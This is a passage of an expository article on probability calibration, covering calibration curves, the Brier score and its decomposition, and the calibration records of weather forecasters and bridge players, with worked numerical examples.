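# Calibration in Five Professions and What It Implies for Judging AI Risk

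## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. A forecaster who says "70%" on a hundred occasions is well calibrated at that level if about seventy of the events happen. Meteorologists and statisticians also call this property reliability. It applies whenever people put probabilities on uncertain matters, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, whether a patient has pneumonia or whether a machine will fail. It also bears on arguments about artificial intelligence, because researchers and public figures now quote probabilities for when AI will reach certain abilities and for whether it will cause a catastrophe. No one can check such a probability on its own, but one can check how well calibrated people have been in the past, and under what conditions.

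For the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a probability expresses a degree of belief, and the world holds no "correct" value to compare it with. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the research up to then, starts from this view but points out that outcomes still provide a check if there are enough of them. Nothing follows from one false proposition that someone had given a probability of 0.7, but if only 25 of 10,000 independent propositions given 0.7 are true, something is wrong with the judgments. The review therefore defines a judge as calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of true propositions among those the judge gives a certain probability equals that probability. A judge whose 80% statements come true 70% of the time is overconfident, and one whose 80% statements come true 95% of the time is underconfident.

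### Drawing and reading a calibration curve

Take an invented forecaster who gives the chance of rain for the next day on sixty occasions, and who only ever uses three numbers.

| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 40% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 80% | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| All | 60 | 24 | 40% |

The table already contains most of what is needed to draw a calibration curve. Lichtenstein and colleagues' method is to collect many probabilities for questions with known answers, sort them into groups of equal or similar probability, calculate what share of each group came true, and plot that share against the average stated probability, which goes on the horizontal axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points would all lie on the diagonal.

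This forecaster's points lie near the diagonal but not on it. On the "80%" days it rained 75% of the time, so the forecaster was a little too sure of rain. On the "10%" days it rained 20% of the time, so the forecaster was too sure of a dry day. A line through those two points is flatter than the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence; a steeper line would indicate underconfidence. The middle point suggests underconfidence, since days with a stated 60% chance of staying dry stayed dry 70% of the time. But that point rests on ten forecasts, and if one more of those days had been wet, it would be on the diagonal.

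*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), a study of intelligence analysts, reduces this to one figure by averaging the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, counting a gap as positive when the forecast was too extreme and negative when it was too timid. For the invented record the average is +0.05, or five percentage points of overconfidence. A curve can also show a bias towards one outcome, which a forecaster can have while being suitably unsure. If every point lies below the diagonal, the forecaster is overstating the chance of the event at low probabilities as well as high ones.

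### Calibration and discrimination

It rained on 40% of the sixty days. Someone who knew this in advance and said "40%" every morning would have been perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow a similar example from earlier work, in which a doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy is right about the frequencies but tells the parents nothing.

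This doctor lacks discrimination, also called resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The invented forecaster has some, since the days in the three groups were wet 20%, 30% and 75% of the time, compared with 40% overall. The further the groups' percentages are from the overall percentage, the better the forecaster has sorted the days.

People can improve at one of calibration and discrimination without improving at the other. Stone and Opel had people make probability judgments about works of art. Participants who received feedback on the accuracy of their own probabilities became less overconfident but no better at discriminating. Teaching people about art history improved their discrimination but made them more overconfident.

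Zhu and Ebert note in teaching material on forecast verification that statistical correction can always fix calibration after the fact but cannot improve discrimination. Anyone with the table above could learn to treat "10%" as 20% and "80%" as 75%, but could not use it to tell which five of the "80%" days would stay dry.

### The Brier score

By 1950 meteorologists had been arguing for half a century over how to grade forecasts. One complaint was that forecasters could "hedge" by giving the forecast that would score best instead of the one they believed. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a US Weather Bureau paper, proposed a score that removes this incentive. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0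 is perfect.

For the sixty rain forecasts:

- the 10% group adds 6 × 0.9² + 24 × 0.1² = 5.1
- the 40% group adds 3 × 0.6² + 7 × 0.4² = 2.2
- the 80% group adds 15 × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8² = 3.8

The total is 11.1, and dividing by 60 gives a Brier score of 0.185. Saying "40%" every day would have scored 0.24, and saying "50%" every day 0.25. (Brier's own version summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large. His worked example, ten real rain forecasts scoring 0.19 against 0.42 for always stating the base rate, becomes 0.095 against 0.21 on the modern scale.)

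The score is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule: forecasters expect their best result when they state what they really believe. The proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q and states p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is a square, so it is smallest when p = q. The second does not depend on p, so reporting a probability above or below what one believes makes the expected score worse.

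Some scores that look sensible don't reward honest forecasts. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, points out that scoring a forecast by its distance from the outcome, instead of the squared distance, would favour forecasts of 0 and 1. A forecaster who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. With squared distance, the expected penalties are 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Trading profit can also be a misleading measure of forecasting skill. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast prediction-market questions, uses the Brier score partly because an agent can raise its trading profit by betting heavily on near-certain events, however good or bad its predictions are.

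The Brier score is proper but not very sensitive to errors. By the algebra above, a forecast that is off by 0.1 worsens the average score by only 0.01, a result that *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) also derives. For rare events the penalty is close to zero. If a disaster happens, a person who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980 and a person who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, although the first thought it ten times as likely. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It separates the two forecasts much more clearly, with scores of 4.6 and 6.9.

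### Splitting the score into its parts

A single number does not tell a forecaster what went wrong. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits exactly into three parts, provided the forecaster uses a limited set of probabilities. In the form that Mandel and Barnes use,

Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration.

Outcome variance is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It measures how hard the questions were, and the forecaster has no control over it. Discrimination is the average squared distance between each group's observed share and the overall base rate, weighted by the number of forecasts in the group. Calibration, in this formula, is the average squared distance between each group's stated probability and its observed share, weighted the same way. It is therefore a penalty, and zero is perfect. For the invented record:

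- Outcome variance = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- Discrimination = (30 × 0.2² + 10 × 0.1² + 20 × 0.35²) / 60 = 0.0625
- Calibration = (30 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.1² + 20 × 0.05²) / 60 = 0.0075

The three terms combine to give 0.24 − 0.0625 + 0.0075 = 0.185, the same score as before. The square root of the calibration term is about 0.09, so the forecaster's probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about nine percentage points. The forecaster would gain far more by learning more about the weather than by correcting this gap, because correcting it completely would only lower the score to 0.1775.

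Real forecasts can also be better calibrated yet have a worse Brier score. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, scored two sets of forecasts of aircraft icing near large American cities. Outlooks made 12 to 18 hours ahead were better calibrated than forecasts made 1 to 8 hours ahead, with calibration terms of 0.01 and 0.02. When the short-range forecasters said 50%, icing occurred only about a quarter of the time. Yet the short-range forecasts had the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21, partly because they discriminated better and partly because icing was less common in their sample, which made the questions easier. So one cannot rank two people by Brier score unless they answered the same questions. Someone who correctly gives 50% to every toss of a fair coin will always score 0.25, while a forecaster with little skill can score much better on rare events.

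### Ranges

For judgments about a quantity, such as a cost or a date, the usual tool is the prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Of twenty 90% ranges, about eighteen should contain the truth. If only twelve do, the ranges were too narrow, which is a form of overconfidence. If all of somebody's ranges contain the truth over a long series, they were probably too wide. As with the base-rate forecaster, good calibration alone proves little, because a person could reach exactly 90% by making nine of every ten ranges absurdly wide and the tenth absurdly narrow. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists a proper score for forecasts of quantities, the continuous ranked probability score, which grades a full probability distribution and in effect adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold.

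People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues collected, 20 to 50% of true values typically fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. In one of them, a 1973 RAND study, 31 people gave ranges for figures such as the future consumer price index, with years of past data supplied for each question. Their ranges missed 42% of the time, even though the historical minimum and maximum would have contained the true value for 11 of the 14 questions.

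How confident a person's forecast appears can also depend a good deal on how the question is asked. In another study from the same review, people who gave ranges missed 34% of the time, while people who judged the probability that the quantity exceeded a given figure missed 5% of the time. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested that people asked for a range start from a best guess and don't move far enough away from it, while people asked about a given figure start near fifty-fifty. Not all the data fit this explanation.

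### Where the measurement gives out

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts rather than of any single forecast, and a surprising outcome does not show that the probability was wrong. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* makes this point for medicine, where no one can observe the true probability that a particular patient will fall ill.

How a set of forecasts is divided can change how well calibrated they appear. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) sorts one summer's rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, into nine, ten and eleven equal bins and gets three noticeably different curves. It also offers a method that removes the choice of bins, but no method can remove the choice of which cases to pool. Suppose that ten of the invented forecaster's "80%" days fell in winter and all ten were wet, while only five of the ten in summer were. The forecaster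 was underconfident in winter and badly overconfident in summer, but the pooled figure of 75% is close to 80%. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a similar result from a 1960 experiment in which five listeners identified words through noise. The listeners seemed well calibrated when all the words were averaged, but they were overconfident about the hard words and underconfident about the easier ones.

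Small samples also make calibration hard to judge. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes twenty forecasts at 80% should expect sixteen to come true, but will see fifteen or fewer 37% of the time. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% when the right figure is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%, and found that this person could have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test. The problem is worst for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If someone says "1%" for each of ten events, the chance that none happens is 90% if 1% is right and still 60% if the true figure is 5%. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the usual way of calculating the calibration term from a small sample overstates how much recalibration would help, because some of the apparent miscalibration is luck.

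Counting forecasts also treats them as independent. Fifty forecasts about the consequences of one election may all fail because of one misjudgment about who would win. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a perfectly consistent judge who learns every earlier outcome before making the next forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, the judge can expect calibration only for events that he or she regards as independent.

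### What most people's probabilities look like

Within these limits, studies generally find that people claim to know more than they do. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) give typical laboratory figures: people are right about 60% of the time when they say 70%, about 75% of the time when they say 90%, and wrong about 20% of the time when they say they are certain. According to Stone and Opel, people are overconfident on questions they get right 50 to 70% of the time and underconfident on those they get right 80 to 100% of the time, though researchers dispute how much of this pattern is a statistical artefact. Knowing a subject does not necessarily make people better calibrated. When Lichtenstein and colleagues tested psychology graduate students on psychology and on general knowledge, the students got 76% right on both and were no better calibrated in their own field. Some experts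 are nonetheless very well calibrated in the judgements they make for a living, and Mandel and Barnes give meteorologists and bridge players as examples.

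## Weather forecasters: rain probabilities checked every day

In 1955 the Travelers Weather Service in Hartford, Connecticut, began telling the public the percentage chance of rain. The US National Weather Service (then the Weather Bureau) tried the idea in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957, and took it nationwide in 1965. Forecasters and the public both resisted at first. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports that by the early 1970s both had come to see the numbers as an important part of the forecast. Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who split the Brier score into its parts, and the statistician Robert Winkler studied these forecasts for years. The programme gave them data that laboratory researchers lacked, because professionals stated a great many probabilities as part of their job, and each could be checked within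 a day or so against whether it had rained.

### What a chance of rain refers to

A probability of precipitation, or PoP, is the chance that at least 0.01 inches will fall at a point in the forecast area during a set period, usually twelve hours. If the chance differs from place to place, the official PoP is the average over the area. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, worked out how this number relates to two others that people mistake for it. The share of the area that a forecaster should expect to get wet is equal to the PoP, because each point adds its own probability to the expected total. The chance that rain falls somewhere in the area is usually higher. It can't be lower than the chance at the likeliest point, since rain there is rain in the area. The numbers fit together like this:

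PoP = (chance of rain somewhere) × (share of the area expected to get wet if it rains anywhere)

A forecaster who is certain that showers will fall on 40% of a city should forecast a 40% chance of rain, and so should one who sees a 40% chance of a storm that brings rain to the whole city.

In May and June 1972, Murphy and Winkler sent questionnaires to 1,015 Weather Service forecasters and got 689 back. Only 40.1% preferred the official definition of rain probability, while 35.6% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area and 14.5% the share of the area that would get wet. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, also found that about half of the forecasters adjusted their forecasts based on how they thought the public read the numbers. Some moved their probabilities towards 0% or 100%, and others moved them towards the base rate. Both are forms of the hedging that Brier's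 score was meant to discourage. Murphy and Winkler recommended training forecasters in probability and statistics, and encouraging them to think about all their forecasts in probabilities, even those that would reach the public as plain statements.

### A forecaster's shift

Weather Service forecasters in the 1970s consulted a range of information, in an order that varied with the forecaster and the weather. One source was itself a probability of rain. The Weather Service calculated it by combining the output of a numerical model of the atmosphere with statistics on what had happened when the model gave similar output in the past, such as how often it had rained when the model predicted 80% relative humidity. Meteorologists call such numbers guidance. The forecaster could accept, adjust or ignore the guidance before issuing a rain probability for each of the next three twelve-hour periods,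 usually as a multiple of 10%. Within 36 hours, the official rain gauge showed whether it had rained in each period.

Forecasters accumulated feedback quickly. In an experiment at the St. Louis office from November 1972 to March 1973, one forecaster made 159 forecasts over 53 shifts. Offices also received statistics on past forecasts. The Weather Bureau's Central Region had a "verification printout" by 1967, when a memorandum by L. A. Hughes explained how to use it to improve rain probabilities. *National Weather Service public forecast verification summary, April 1973 to March 1978* (1981), a report by the Weather Service's parent agency, NOAA, covers rain probabilities and temperatures at up to 92 stations.

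### How well calibrated the forecasters were

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes in the United States that forecasters could make such forecasts "in a reliable manner". Their review for statisticians, *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), compared this record with probability forecasting in other fields. The experiments of 1972 and 1973 show the forecasters' abilities and limits in more detail.

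In St. Louis, fourteen forecasters made 771 sets of forecasts. Each set covered twelve hours and included the average chance of rain at a point in the metropolitan area, the chance at each of five rain gauges, the share of the area that would get wet, and the chance of rain at one or more of twenty gauges. The average stated chance of rain at a point was within 0.2 percentage points of the observed frequency of 22.7%. The forecasters were slightly underconfident. It rained a little less often than they said when they gave low probabilities, and a little more often when they gave high ones.

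The same people did much worse on the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Their forecasts averaged 24.0%, and it rained somewhere 33.2% of the time. In 59 of the 771 sets, they gave the whole area a lower chance than a single gauge inside it, which cannot be right. Winkler and Murphy had printed the definitions on every response sheet, so the forecasters had the right question but lacked practice with it. The Weather Service normally checked rain at one gauge, and a forecaster who misjudged the chance of rain somewhere in the city would never have found out. Meteorologists are likewise no better calibrated than other people on general-knowledge questions. The sample is smaller than it looks, though, because the 771 sets covered only 265 twelve-hour periods, most of which appear three times at different lead times, and five of the fourteen forecasters made 83% of the forecasts.

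In a Denver experiment on prediction intervals, four experienced forecasters gave ranges for the day's high and low temperatures. Two chose one range they expected to contain the true temperature half the time and another they expected to contain it three-quarters of the time. The other two used ranges 5°F and 9°F wide, centred on their best guess, and stated the probability that the temperature would fall inside each.

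| Task | Stated probability | Temperature fell inside |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a 50% range | 50% | 45% |
| Choose a 75% range | 75% | 73% |
| Give a probability for a 5°F range | 60% on average | 46% |
| Give a probability for a 9°F range | 80% on average | 66% |

The two forecasters who chose their own temperature ranges were close to perfectly calibrated, unlike the laboratory volunteers, whose ranges were too narrow. The other two forecasters were clearly overconfident. In the laboratory, by contrast, people do worse when they must produce a range than when they judge a figure that someone else supplies. The first pair's method may have helped. They built each range from a series of fifty-fifty judgments, starting with the temperature they thought the true value was equally likely to be above or below. But with only two people using each method, the results could also differ because the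 people did.

### Thirteen million forecasts

Much larger comparisons came later, when researchers could collect forecasts from the web. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers 169,163 forecasts by the American television and web forecaster for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. The forecasts ranged from the same day to nine days ahead. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) covers 12.8 million forecasts for 734 stations over two years from November 2008, made by the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and a smaller company, CustomWeather.

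They compared the three by skill score, which is the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score beats that of someone who always states the base rate. A perfect forecaster gets 100%, and a negative score means that the base rate would have been the better forecast. The invented forecaster of the previous section would get 23%. The scores for October to March were:

| Days ahead | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
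|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.9% | 42.0% | 43.8% |
| 2 | 40.9% | 36.9% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 32.9% | 26.9% | 34.5% |
| 4 | – | 21.4% | 28.2% |
| 5 | – | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| 6 | – | 11.7% | 15.4% |
| 7 | – | 5.6% | −9.9% |
| 8 | – | −4.1% | −12.4% |
| 9 | – | −8.0% | −17.1% |

(CustomWeather forecast for 24 hours at a time and the others for 12, so its column is only roughly comparable.)

Over the first six days, the forecasts in the table mostly lose discrimination rather than calibration. Bickel and colleagues split the scores and found that discrimination fell steadily with lead time while the calibration penalty stayed small and almost constant. The earlier Weather Channel data do show calibration worsening somewhat in the middle of the scale. In principle, calibration need not get worse with lead time, because a forecaster who knows less can stay calibrated by moving closer to the base rate. CustomWeather's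 forecasts for six days ahead did this, bunching around the average frequency of rain.

Calibration does collapse from the seventh or eighth day ahead, because of how the companies made the numbers. The Weather Channel's staff rarely edited forecasts more than six days ahead, so the public saw what the computers produced. In the 2004–06 data, the two most common forecasts for eight days ahead were 0% and 60%, which together made up 44% of the total. For nine days ahead, Bickel and Kim found that rain followed between 12% and 32% of the time, whatever the stated probability. A company that published the base rate every day would have had a skill score of zero, which is better than The Weather Channel's score at that range. CustomWeather's founder told Bickel and colleagues that beyond that point the company had to derive its probabilities from predicted rainfall totals, and that the method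 needed improvement.

The Weather Service was not perfectly calibrated either, and it tended to underestimate the chance of rain. Its warm-season forecasts for three days ahead averaged 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of this gap arose because its website never showed 0% and seldom showed 10%, so the researchers had to count a blank as 0%. Only its 10% and 90% forecasts for the next day passed a strict statistical test of calibration, but the samples were so large that tiny errors were enough to fail it. With 10,000 forecasts of 50%, a gap of 1.3 percentage points is enough. Adding five percentage points to every next-day forecast between 40% and 80% would have removed much of the error.

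### The missing 50% and the lean towards rain

The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain, because it believed that people would take 50% to mean "we don't know". In the first data set, its forecasts for three days ahead were 40% on 1,486 occasions, 60% on 720 and 50% on only 231. Where it rains on about a fifth of days, a 50% forecast is informative, since it more than doubles the usual chance. The policy distorts the calibration curve, because days on which the forecaster believes the chance is 50% end up in the 40% and 60% groups. Shifting a forecast by ten points barely changes the Brier score, so the scoring gave the company little reason to stop.

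The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts leaned towards rain. It rained on only 5.5% of the 4,930 occasions when they gave a 20% chance, and from April to September they averaged 26.2% while it rained 17.6% of the time. Bickel and Kim suggest the lean came from how the forecasts were edited. The company's forecasters edited the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest changes that would make the other numbers consistent with it. The program treated any probability up to 29% as a dry forecast, so it may have left a 20% unchanged when 5% would have been more accurate. A popular alternative explanation is commercial: people complain when they get wet after a dry forecast, but not when they carry an umbrella for nothing.

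The later data don't fit well with a steady commercial bias toward forecasting rain. In the warm half of the year, next-day forecasts were 6.4 points too wet in 2004–06 but less than one point too wet in 2008–10. In the cool half, the excess grew from 1.4 points to 3.2. Forecasts for three to seven days ahead had become too dry. The second study left out same-day forecasts, where the bias had been strongest, so it can't show whether the bias persisted there.

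The comparison does support the view that an organisation's purpose and tools affect its calibration. The Weather Channel had professional meteorologists and could see the Weather Service's public forecasts. Yet in the American Northeast, when both forecast the same twelve-hour periods with the same lead time, its skill scores were 11 to 25% below the Weather Service's in the cool season and 1 to 23% below in the warm season. The avoidance of 50% forecasts is the only distortion that clearly comes from trying to please an audience. Nobody has shown how much of the skill gap, which is modest, has the same cause.

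### Rare events and long horizons

All of these results are for forecasts of at least 0.01 inches of rain, so a drizzle and a flood count the same. That much rain falls on roughly one day in five. A good record on these forecasts is weak evidence about a forecaster's probabilities for tornadoes or extreme rainfall, which are much harder to check.

The percentage of forecasts that were correct is no help in judging a forecaster. In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States had been right, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*. He had counted every correct "no tornado" as a success. Where tornadoes strike on fewer than 5% of occasions, someone who always says "no" will also be right more than 95% of the time. Finley's forecasts were also yes or no rather than probabilities, so their calibration can't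 be checked.

Probabilities for rare events can be checked, but it takes a very long time. Bickel and colleagues' test puts a margin of 2.576 × √(f(1 − f)/N) around a stated probability f after N forecasts. If a forecaster gives a tornado a chance of one in a thousand, checking that figure to within half its value would take about 26,500 forecasts, among which 26 or 27 tornadoes should occur. A forecaster who made one such forecast a day would need 73 years. A weather service with 734 stations could make the same number of forecasts in five weeks. But one outbreak can hit many stations at once, so those forecasts would provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. The short-range icing forecasts that Brown scored, in which "50%" was far too high, suggest that probabilities for less familiar hazards can be badly calibrated.

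Forecasts made months ahead can also be miscalibrated because the base rate changes. The seasonal outlooks that US government forecasters issued for 1995 to 1998 started from the climate of 1961 to 1990. The later years were warmer and wetter, so the stated probabilities were far from the observed frequencies and the forecasts scored very low on skill. They still discriminated well, since wet seasons, for example, came more often when the forecasters had given them a higher chance.

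### How much credit belongs to the computers

Forecasters see statistical guidance before they make a forecast, so their calibration might come from the guidance. Murphy and Winkler tested this in the winter of 1972–73 with nine forecasters at Great Falls, Montana, and six at Seattle. Each forecaster looked at everything except the guidance and wrote down a probability of rain, then looked at the guidance and wrote down another. At Great Falls, the guidance scored slightly better than the forecasters. At Seattle, it scored worse. There, the guidance gave rain an average chance of 42.8%, while the forecasters gave it 34.9% before seeing the guidance and 35.1% after, so the guidance barely changed their average forecast.

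This evidence suggests that the forecasters reached their probabilities without relying on the guidance, though they could presumably still consult the numerical models' other output. But the evidence is limited. Neither the forecasters' points nor the guidance's lay close to the diagonal at either office, and many points were based on few forecasts. The design also made the guidance look less influential than it was in daily work, where forecasters did not have to wait until the end to consult it.

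In NOAA's figures for 1973 to 1977, local offices still beat the central guidance on temperature and rain, but their lead generally shrank over the five years. The Weather Channel's human-edited forecasts of 2004–06 were far better than its unedited ones, but the unedited ones were for more than six days ahead, so the comparison doesn't show that people forecast better than computers. Poor calibration in computer forecasts can also be corrected. Bickel and colleagues point out that anyone could use their results to recalibrate the companies' long-range forecasts, which would turn the negative skill scores positive. The recalibrated forecasts would look much less decisive, because fewer of them would be far from the base rate.

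By 2015 people and computers shared the work of producing the Weather Service's official forecasts. *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts* (Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth, 2015) describes a national digital database that forecasters at the local offices filled, with statistical guidance of the 1970s type still running alongside. Forecasting centres had also begun to get probabilities from ensembles, in which a computer runs the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If rain falls in 30 of 50 runs, the raw chance of rain is 60%. These raw chances need correcting too. ECMWF, the European centre for medium-range forecasts, tested a statistical correction on a 52-member ensemble with forecasts from January 2002 to March 2014. It judged the result by the continuous ranked probability score, which it also used for its headline figures on ensemble rain forecasts. In 2025 the centre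 began running machine-learning models, including an ensemble, alongside its physics-based models. It can still check the probabilities against the weather a few days later, whether they come from people or from either kind of model.

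## Bridge players: experts and amateurs on the same hands

Bridge players, like weather forecasters, judge chances repeatedly and soon learn the outcome. A tournament session can run to more than twenty deals, each over within minutes. Unlike forecasters, bridge players help bring about the result they are judging, and they seldom state a number. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) point out in *Calibration and incentives* that players have good reasons to think about the odds on every deal, but rarely do so explicitly and never say them aloud before the deal is over. Nobody scores these private estimates, so researchers who want to know how good they are have to ask players for them.

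### What a contract is and what its odds are worth

Two pairs of partners play bridge with a 52-card pack, 13 cards to each player. In each of 13 rounds, called tricks, everyone plays one card and the best card wins. Before play starts, the pairs hold an auction, bidding on how many tricks they will take, and the highest bid becomes the contract. One member of the pair that wins the auction, the declarer, plays both partners' cards while the other, the dummy, sits out. The declarer must take at least the promised number of tricks, which players call making the contract. The other pair, the defenders, try to make the contract fail.

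Higher contracts score more but fail more often, so a pair has to estimate its chances to decide how high to bid. *Why this "Rule of Thumb"?* (2024), a discussion on a bridge website, covers a common case from team matches, where two tables play the same cards and the teams compare results. A pair can stop at nine tricks or bid ten, which earns a large bonus if it succeeds. Compared with a pair that stopped, a pair that bids ten gains 6 match points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it falls one trick short, so bidding ten is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 5/11, or 45.5%. On some deals the rules make a pair "vulnerable", which raises both bonuses and penalties. The gain is then 10 and the loss 6, so the threshold falls to 6/16, or 37.5%.

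Bridge players can calculate some chances exactly. If a contract depends only on which opponent holds a missing king, it has a 50% chance and is worth bidding. If it also needs the opponents' five cards in another suit to divide three and two, which happens 68% of the time, the chance falls to 34% and the pair should stop bidding before they reach it. Players usually know much less during the auction, because each has seen only 13 cards and must infer the rest from the bids.

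Defenders can bet against a contract by "doubling" it, which raises the penalty for failure and the reward for success. Doubling a non-vulnerable contract to win ten tricks with spades as trumps gives the declarer's side an extra 170 points if the contract succeeds and the defenders an extra 50 if it fails by one trick. If the contract can't fail by more than one trick, doubling gains the defenders points on average only when failure is at least 77% likely.

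Some errors of judgment lose more points than others. A pair that thinks it is certain to make a contract when its real chance is 78% loses nothing in the bidding, because it would bid the contract either way. The same mistake can lose points during the play, if the declarer risks a contract that seems safe to win an extra trick. In a team match the extra trick is worth about 1 match point and the contract about 10, so the risk is worth taking only if it will fail less than one time in eleven.

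### Keren's experts and amateurs

The best-known evidence that bridge players can be well calibrated is the psychologist Gideon Keren's 1987 paper *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge*. Once the auction had settled the contract, Keren asked players for the probability that the declarer would make it. Sixteen top Dutch players gave one probability each for 28 deals, and 28 club amateurs did the same for 24 of those deals.

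| | Experts | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 16 | 28 |
| Deals | 28 | 24 |
| Probabilities given | 448 | 672 |
| Share of judgments at 100% | 2.5% | 29% |
| Contracts that failed after a 100% judgment | none | 22% |
| Average over- or underconfidence | −0.046 | +0.107 |

On average, the amateurs were about eleven percentage points overconfident and the experts about five points underconfident. The groups differed most in their predictions of 100%. Amateurs made about 195 of these, and the contract failed in about 43 cases. Experts made about eleven, and all were right.

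The amateurs also favoured their own side. The pair trying to make the contract gave it a higher chance of success than the pair trying to defeat it did. The two pairs hold different cards, so their estimates can reasonably differ on a single deal, but over many deals both pairs' average probabilities should match the share of contracts that succeed, because they are judging the same contracts.

Some of the amateurs' overconfidence may have come from misjudging the play rather than the cards. An amateur could see correctly that the cards were good enough for ten tricks, put the probability at 100%, and then watch an amateur declarer take nine. Expert declarers with the same cards would have made fewer such mistakes. The two groups also bid for themselves, so although using identical cards made the comparison fairer, they could be estimating their chances in different contracts on the same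 deal.

### How much 448 judgments can prove

Keren's samples contain fewer independent outcomes than forecasts. The four people at each table judged the same contract, so the experts' 448 probabilities cover only 112 contracts and the amateurs' 672 cover only 168. A contract that succeeded through a lucky distribution of the cards counted for or against all four forecasts. Results at different tables were also not fully independent, because every table had the same cards.

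Even if the 112 expert contracts had been independent, chance alone would typically move their success rate by up to 4.7 percentage points, so luck could easily have produced the experts' underconfidence of 4.6 points. For 168 independent amateur contracts, the figure is 3.9 points, well below the amateurs' error of 10.7 points. But if all seven amateur tables had always got the same result on a deal, there would have been only 24 separate outcomes, and chance could have moved the average by about ten points. The true figure must lie between these extremes. Bad luck with the deals is a less likely explanation for the amateurs' result because the experts did not show the same error on the same cards.

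The experts were right all eleven times they gave a probability of 100%, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If players at the same table agreed, those eleven judgments could cover as few as three contracts. Even with the amateurs' failure rate of 22%, three contracts would all succeed 47% of the time. The experts also rarely claimed certainty, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the cards fell.

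Averaging across the sixteen experts can also hide individual errors that cancel out, as pooling winter and summer did for the invented rain forecaster. Each expert gave only 28 probabilities, too few for a useful calibration curve, so Keren's data support a claim about top players as a group but not about any one of them.

### Paying amateurs to be accurate

Krawczyk and Wilamowski repeated the experiment with amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw in 2019, and also tested whether money helps. After each auction, players privately wrote down the chance that the declarer would make the contract. The researchers collected 2,318 forecasts from 190 players, who answered on an average of about 12 of the 27 deals. Keren's amateur group had several times fewer players and forecasts.

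The players' forecasts carried some information but were poorly calibrated. Contracts they rated impossible or very unlikely succeeded about 40% of the time, and those they rated certain or nearly certain succeeded only about 75% of the time. The 75% figure is close to Keren's result for amateurs who said 100%. The average forecast was 68.8%, which the paper's regressions imply was about eight points too high.

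At two of the tournaments, three players drawn at random received 100 złoty each, about €23, for taking part. At the other two, three players drawn at random received between 0 and 200 złoty each, depending on the accuracy of their forecasts as measured by the Brier score. Players there were told only that the prize depended on accuracy. Tying the prize to accuracy made no detectable difference to forecasting errors.

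This is weak evidence against incentives in general, because the payment was tiny. Suppose the prize rose linearly as the Brier score improved, and forty people took part. A player who cut their score by 0.05, a large improvement, would have earned 10 złoty more if drawn. With a 3 in 40 chance of being drawn, the improvement was worth 0.75 złoty on average, or about 17 euro cents. Everyone at a tournament also had the same terms, so the comparison rests on two tournaments of each kind. Krawczyk and Wilamowski add that the players may have been trying hard already. Earlier laboratory studies that they review disagree. Paying for accurate probabilities improved calibration in a 1993 experiment, but in a 1997 experiment American volunteers looked more overconfident when researchers inferred their confidence from bets than when they asked for it directly.

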